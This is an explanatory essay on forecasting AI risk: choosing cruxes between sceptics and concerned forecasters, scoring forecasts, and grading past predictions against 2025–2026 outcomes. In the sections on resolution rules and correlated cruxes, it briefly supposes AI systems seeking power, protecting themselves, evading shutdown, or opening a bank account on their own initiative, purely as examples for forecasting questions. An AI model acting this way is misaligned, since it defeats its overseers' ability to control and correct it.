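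Rosenberg and colleagues suggest further reasons why none of their questions did better. An answer in 2030 leaves 70 years in which things could go well or badly. Sceptics who start at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%, so their expected shifts have to be small. The participants may also have missed better questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute doubts that any single question could close most of such a wide gap, because if one could, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

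The best crux also depends on who is arguing. The researchers compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question, which they asked in two versions, was the best shared crux for 49 of those pairs. A different question would have worked better for the other 72, so two people who want to settle a disagreement may need a crux other than the one that suits the typical pair.

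### Why economic growth was a weak crux

Participants in the study estimated how likely the American economy was to grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. The median concerned participant said 25% and the median sceptic 10%. Neither would have changed their forecast of catastrophe on learning the answer, although people who argue about AI often treat its effect on the economy as the obvious test.

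Participants' notes suggest why. Some pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s, so another such period wouldn't prove much about AI. Many saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe. Others saw two opposing connections, since a boom might mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous or that people had learned to control it well enough to make money from it.

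Asking about stronger growth didn't solve the problem. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. A good shared crux needs a disagreement like this, but the participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 would have become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. The question was the most informative one for the concerned group, but on average its answer would have increased the disagreement between the groups. Economic growth could still be a good crux in a dispute about jobs or productivity, where both sides accept that it matters.

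### Better questions and maps of the debate

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* to find better questions. A *conditional tree* is a branching diagram of possible events in which the chance of each event depends on which earlier ones have happened. The interviewers asked for events that would substantially change the person's forecast of extinction and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, given the earlier events in the tree. They turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules, and eight superforecasters judged how informative each one was.

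The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which society responds ineffectively, had 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

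This was an easy comparison to win, because people choose popular questions for being interesting, not for signalling extinction. The eight judges were also relatively sceptical about the risk and tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about what AI could do and whether developers had aligned it. The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and only one or two questions from each.

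Another weakness of any list of cruxes is that people may divide the world into different parts. Hickman and Agrawal give the example of Arjun, who thinks about how competent institutions are in general, and Bernice, who judges each institution separately. Arjun would see two questions about how governments would handle two crises as almost the same question, while Bernice would see them as completely different. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each person draw their own tree and then put probabilities on the other's. The two can then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, what it would mean, or which events go together. An event that appears in only one tree may be one the other person has never considered.

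The evidence so far comes from a very small test at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the people in a session wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them without knowing who had written what. Cruxes from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an already old language model, did better on average than the people's. This suggests that AI could cheaply take over part of the work.

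The most ambitious map of the debate about AI risk is in Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a 2022 report by Sam Clarke, David Manheim and other researchers. It draws disputed claims as boxes, with arrows to the claims that depend on them. One part covers what human evolution and other analogies imply about how hard it is to make a system more intelligent, which affects the parts about how fast AI will improve. A reader can use the map to see which conclusions would change if an analogy failed. But the project made more progress on the structure of the debate than on how probable the claims are, and someone who thinks in different terms, as Bernice does, may not find their reasoning in it.

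### What current expert panels ask

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly puts new questions to the same people. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered its second round. Some rounds test a particular mechanism. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers questions designed around the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round repeated a question from the summer of 2025, so researchers can begin to see who has changed their mind.

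The ninth round concerned major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and another about a catastrophe on that scale that AI directly causes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts gave a catastrophe related to AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance of happening by 2050.

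MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports seemingly very different results from another panel, whose 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Those areas include fraud and loss of privacy, which nobody expects to kill a tenth of humanity, so the two panels almost certainly define "catastrophe" differently. The panels also consist of different people, and we can't tell from the published percentages alone how much that matters.

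AI systems may soon answer many of these questions too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasts, which are needed to find a crux, among the remaining challenges.

### How questions go wrong

A vague resolution rule can make a real crux look worthless. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought it mattered whether AI systems with different aims would tend to seek power and protect themselves. But when the researchers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030, the question had no value to the median member of either group. One participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce. Another complained that everything depended on who was judging and called his own forecast "essentially meaningless".

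The choice of judge can also make a question less useful. If most people who had thought carefully about aligning AI agreed by 2030 on a solution that should work in principle, the median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't have changed theirs. The concerned group was to choose the experts who decided whether this had happened, and the sceptics had little reason to trust those experts.

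Events can also satisfy a rule even though the thing it was meant to detect hasn't happened. James, a sceptic, pointed out that AI might have the abilities in the METR question "only barely", and that the question didn't require it to harm anyone. Another question asked whether developers would shut down an expensive AI system after it had sought power, and opening a bank account on its own initiative was enough to count as seeking power. If a shopping assistant opened an account nobody had asked for, and its maker then withdrew the assistant, that might satisfy the rule.

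People who expect AI to be dangerous may picture an alarming event when they read a forecasting question, while sceptics reading the same question picture a technicality. The two sides then forecast different events without realising it. To prevent this, each side could describe the least impressive event that would count as a yes. If that event would change nobody's mind, they could tighten the rule for a yes.

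*Correlated cruxes* cause a different error, which is to add up their effects as if they were independent. If one crux closes 5% of a gap, twenty of them may not close all of it, because the answer to one question can help predict the answer to another. An AI that can evade shutdown, for example, is probably also good at writing software. In an extreme case, the institute asked the METR question twice, once for a ten-minute forecast and once for an hour's work. The two versions were expected to close 5.7% and 5.4% of the gap, and adding those figures would count the same event twice. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that depended on several events together, so nobody knows how much of the gap a combination would close.

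Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two deadly events of increasing size, well above their usual forecast. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, well below the usual forecast. Perhaps participants had realised that such events would frighten governments into acting. The researchers also discarded 13 forecasts whose numbers contradicted each other. Before relying on a crux, it is worth asking for the same forecasts again a week later.

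### Why the reasons need recording

A probability without its reasoning is hard to use. Suppose three people who each started at 50% now give a 70% chance that a company will automate its AI research by 2030. If each found separate evidence, the combined odds are

(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

or about 93%. If all three read the same report, the answer is still 70%. The three numbers are identical in both cases, and only a note of what each person relied on shows which calculation is right.

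Averages also omit forecasters' reasons. The median forecasts on economic growth would not have shown that ten participants saw a boom as a bad sign and eight saw it as a good one. For the ten-minute forecasts, the researchers collected only brief notes, so they often can't tell whether a question failed because its subject was irrelevant or because it was poorly worded.

Even a numerical forecast can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the progress of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of the scenario. But if everybody were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, it would have no chance of being the most popular of the three scenarios. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the wording was corrected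 after criticism. In February 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained about a summary of a later round. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the summary left out details about the superforecasters' views that were in the full report.

Next to each probability, a forecaster can briefly note the main facts behind it and their sources, the past cases they had in mind, and what they would forecast after each possible answer. When most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, readers can use these notes to check whether the forecasters who were right also gave the right reasons.

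## Scoring forecasts built on different comparisons

Many forecasts about AI have already reached their deadlines, or have come true or failed early. Scoring them helps show whether people who compare AI to electricity, a new species or a remote worker have expected too much or too little of it. But the answer depends heavily on which claims the scorer picks and what the scorer compares them with.

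### How to score a forecast

The scorer needs the forecaster's original words, because people often misremember what others predicted. The forecast must also include a date and a measure that anyone can look up. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, for example, Murray repeats the popular but false story that AI's founders expected to solve artificial general intelligence in a summer. Their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop predicted only "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, which is too vague to score.

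The next step is to separate capability (what AI can do), diffusion (who uses it and for how much of their work) and social effect (what happens to output, jobs or opinion as a result). "AI will write 90% of code" could be true of what AI can do and of what happens at one company, but false of the whole economy. A forecaster may be right about capability but wrong about diffusion or social effect, and a single overall score would hide that.

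When the forecaster gave a probability, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that he had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, so his score is

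(0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86

Someone who had answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and someone who had answered 90% would have scored 0.01.

The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is q but reports p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q. Without the squaring, a person who believed 70% would do best by saying 100%.

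The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 7% scores 0.86 and one who gave it 0.1% scores almost 1, although the second was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, −ln(p) for an event that happens, gives them 2.7 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is better for claims about catastrophes, where the dispute is often between 0.1% and 10%.

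A score should also be compared with a baseline. Scores differ little among good forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* reports that the professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat someone who answers 50% to every question by only 0.13. Two useful baselines are predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the recent trend will continue. A forecaster who can't beat them may still have good reasons for their forecasts, but their record doesn't show it.

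Forecasters can make scoring easier by choosing their claims well. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades ten predictions made in pairs, one easier and one harder in each of five subjects. The forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities are sound, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If it manages all ten, the forecaster was too cautious, even though every easier prediction was right.

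### Older records

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like other people's. These findings are a reason to distrust the dates, but they don't score the predictions for accuracy, because most of the dates were still in the future.

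In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely to appear in the last third of the twentieth century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did. Albright thought steady trends had made those fields easier to predict. The failure of most technology forecasts is therefore a weaker reason to doubt a forecast that extends a long trend in computing.

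People have disagreed about a forecasting record because they sampled it differently. Metaculus was responding to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance" when it analysed all the AI forecasts on its site and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. It said the claim was true only of a small subset of the questions.

### The tournament of 2022

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk drew its sceptics from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to results AI later achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks of competition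 mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every row. This may not mean that the experts understood AI better, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the experts made the larger errors on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters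 had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen, where it was slow. The superforecasters tended to assume that the world changes slowly, an assumption that also shaped their views on extinction. The result is stronger evidence about the effect of that assumption than about anyone's knowledge of language models.

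The four AI results are also less evidence than they seem. For each row, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' shows how strongly the result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence for trusting the experts' view of AI if the four results were independent. But the same advances in language models produced all four, and two of the four tests are about mathematics. If we treat the results as one event, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

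Most individual forecasters in the tournament were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the trend. They clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but on average they did not beat this rule or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The two rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

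### Forecasts made in 2025

More recent forecasters knew about ChatGPT but still mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of LEAP, the institute's expert panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

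In another set of forecasts, 421 people predicted at the start of 2025 where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people who expected powerful AI soon. The table includes their median forecast of public concern, and the other forecasts come from Todd's review.

| Kind of claim | Forecast | What happened |
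|---|---|---|
| Capability | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability | A METR time horizon of 3 hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Diffusion | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
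| Diffusion | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Social effect | No large effect on GDP or employment yet (most forecasters) | None yet |
| Social effect | 2% of Americans call technology the country's main problem by the end of 2025 (median of the 421) | About 0.6% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the panel as a whole missed by more than the table shows. Expectations for later years were also low. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected scores on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, as measured by the Forecasting Research Institute, to reach at least 60% by 2030. The best score had nearly reached 60% by the end of 2025.

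The 421 survey respondents were much more accurate on benchmarks than on revenue. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 41%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on one programming test and too low on tests of hacking and computer use. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies earned $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion, even with the fastest growth that many respondents assumed.

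It is harder to say how a simple trend would have done. On FrontierMath, the best score rose during December 2024 from 2% to 24%, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Here is what someone would have predicted for mid-September 2026 by extending the trend from then to the end of 2025:

| Starting score in December 2024 | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 89% |
| 24% | 53% | 54% |

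All four predictions are below the actual 94%, but one is close and another is little more than half of it. A scorer who chose the trend after the event could therefore make a forecaster look good or bad, so the trend has to be fixed in advance, like the forecast.

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. After progress sped up in 2024, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. On an S-curve, the natural measure of a step is the change in ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. This change is 0.71 for the first rise and 0.81 for the second, but only 0.2 for a rise from 10% to 12%. Neither mistake has much to do with whether AI is like electricity or like a person, so two people who picture AI the same way could still make very different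 forecasts if they read a graph differently.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives nearly the opposite impression from Todd's review. By September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, the one about the Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Hinton's prediction about radiologists and three predictions for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce.

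The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are mostly bold claims with early dates. Three of the four failures concern AI taking over work. Someone who collected loud doubts could produce an equally bad record for sceptics. Todd recalls that in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

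### Grading a story

A scenario such as *AI 2027* gives few probabilities, so it has no Brier score. Its makers instead estimate how fast events have moved compared with the story. In August 2026 they put the real pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. In the 16 months since publication, events had covered about 11 to 14 months of the story.

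In the story, China's government merges its companies' AI projects and gathers computing power for them by mid-2026. The team saw no sign that this had happened, but judged the story about right on how far Chinese models trail American ones. The team called public attention its largest error. The survey it had chosen to measure attention showed no increase, though the team wondered whether it had picked a poor survey. The 421 forecasters had also overestimated public concern. The story's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

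This is a good record for such a detailed story, but the grading is generous. The team chose the measures and marked its own work. Grading by pace also makes failure almost impossible, because any progress in AI will match the story at some percentage of its speed. Someone who expected ordinary growth with no intelligence explosion could have described much the same 2025 and 2026. *AI 2027*'s distinctive claim is that progress accelerates sharply once AI automates coding and then research, and at the measured pace events have not reached that stage. The score so far supports the team's judgement about the period before the acceleration more than its belief in the acceleration itself.

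Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* made predictions for the years up to 2026, and he reviews them with his interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Writing before ChatGPT existed, he predicted that a training run would cost over $100 million by 2023, that developers would turn from making models bigger to letting them work longer on each answer, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He also expected that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by now, which was too low, and that there would be no effect on GDP, which seems right.

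His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda to increase enormously and political camps to end up with separate internets. He accepts that he was probably wrong, but adds that nobody outside the companies and bot farms can measure the propaganda well. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that developers would build capable agents, but he was wrong about how. He expected them to train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. A score based only on outcomes would give him full credit for agents and miss this error, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse his reasoning. He also says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

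### New science before 2029

In the joint statement Asterisk published in November 2025, both sides of the *AI 2027* debate also expected that AI systems in early 2029 "will not be able to independently discover new science".

Ten months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

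Whether the shared expectation has failed depends on what counts as "independently" and as "science". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. Even if he is right, this is one result among hundreds, so it wouldn't show that the expectation held. A better defence of the expectation is that mathematics is unlike much of science, since it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research questions in the same year, reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

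The expectation has arguably already failed for mathematics, more than two years before its date. It remains open for sciences that need experiments or a good choice of question. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks explains why mathematics came first, but the sentence they signed made no exception for it. Their opponents signed it too, although they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The failure is evidence that both sides underestimated this ability, but only weak evidence about which picture of AI is better.

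### AI against human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events is easier to check. AI and these teams became closely matched in 2026.

Metaculus regularly gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and to AI forecasting programs, or bots. The table shows how the team of the ten best bots scored against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won.

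| Period | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. In the spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gave a range of −4.9 to +2.4 for the bots' true score, so the bots may already have been slightly ahead. Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer ranking.

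In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, and one had moved ahead of them on questions from prediction markets. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since then.

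Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor stress teams in their prediction. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

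*Beyond Brier* (2026) tests how much general-purpose language models add to public market prices. On average, combining a model's forecast with the market price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1%, and newer models did no better than those of 2024. A Brier score can't show how little a model adds, because a forecast that copies a good market price also scores well. The finding may not hold for the specialised systems that now lead the rankings.

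Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but the evidence has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he notes that bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, and he thinks they have come close to the best humans. He works with a company that makes one of these bots. He used to believe that forecasting depended on judgement gained from living in the world, but now suspects that people often use judgement because they lack time for analysis.

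The prediction has held so far, because AI has drawn level with human forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. If trained teams are already near the lowest possible error, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, AI will catch up and then stop improving much. If Alexander is right that the limit need not be so near, AI could catch up and keep improving. A draw is expected at some point under both views, so it doesn't support the reasoning behind the prediction. The next year or two of results will separate the two views better than the last two years have. A fair test would need current human teams, questions about politics and war, and no market price for the AI to copy.

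### Use without visible profit

Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast is about diffusion, where the record looks different. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The overall share was nearly 10% in the summer of 2025, but part of the rise probably comes from a broader survey question, which now asks about any business function, not just producing goods and services.

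In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit from AI was unchanged at 37%.

These figures count against the forecast that AI would spread through offices like a newly hired workforce as soon as it could do impressive work. Models can solve famous mathematical problems, but most companies do not yet report that AI has changed their profits. This fits the comparison with electricity, because factories used electric motors for years before productivity rose much. But the flat 37% counts companies rather than money, so it would stay the same if the companies that already benefited began to benefit ten times as much.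 The fast growth in AI revenue suggests that some customers are finding more uses.

The figures also don't count against *AI 2027*, because its scenario requires only a few AI companies to use AI intensively. A national average could look much the same for another year whether that forecast is right or wrong. The forecast that diffusion takes decades is even harder to score, because a forecast of slow change followed by a sudden acceleration also predicts one or two years of slow change.

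### From short-range accuracy to long-range claims

People would like to use forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe about 2050 or 2100. The 2022 tournament was designed partly to test whether this works, and the results so far are discouraging. Participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, from AI or anything else.

Of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A possible reason is that people have late timelines for different reasons. Some expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Others expect them to rise quickly but think they reveal little about real work, so a year of fast-rising scores doesn't refute their view. Forecasters who agree about future scores may still disagree about what follows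 from high scores, and a record of predicting benchmarks doesn't test that disagreement.

The records are still useful. Most forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities, and they should ask which assumption caused the error and whether their long-range forecasts rely on it too. A superforecaster who doubted rapid AI progress because ambitious technologies usually take decades has more to reconsider than one who expected rapid progress but thinks an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone.

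More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Forecasters who expect little to happen can therefore be right for years without learning much about whether their view of AI is correct.
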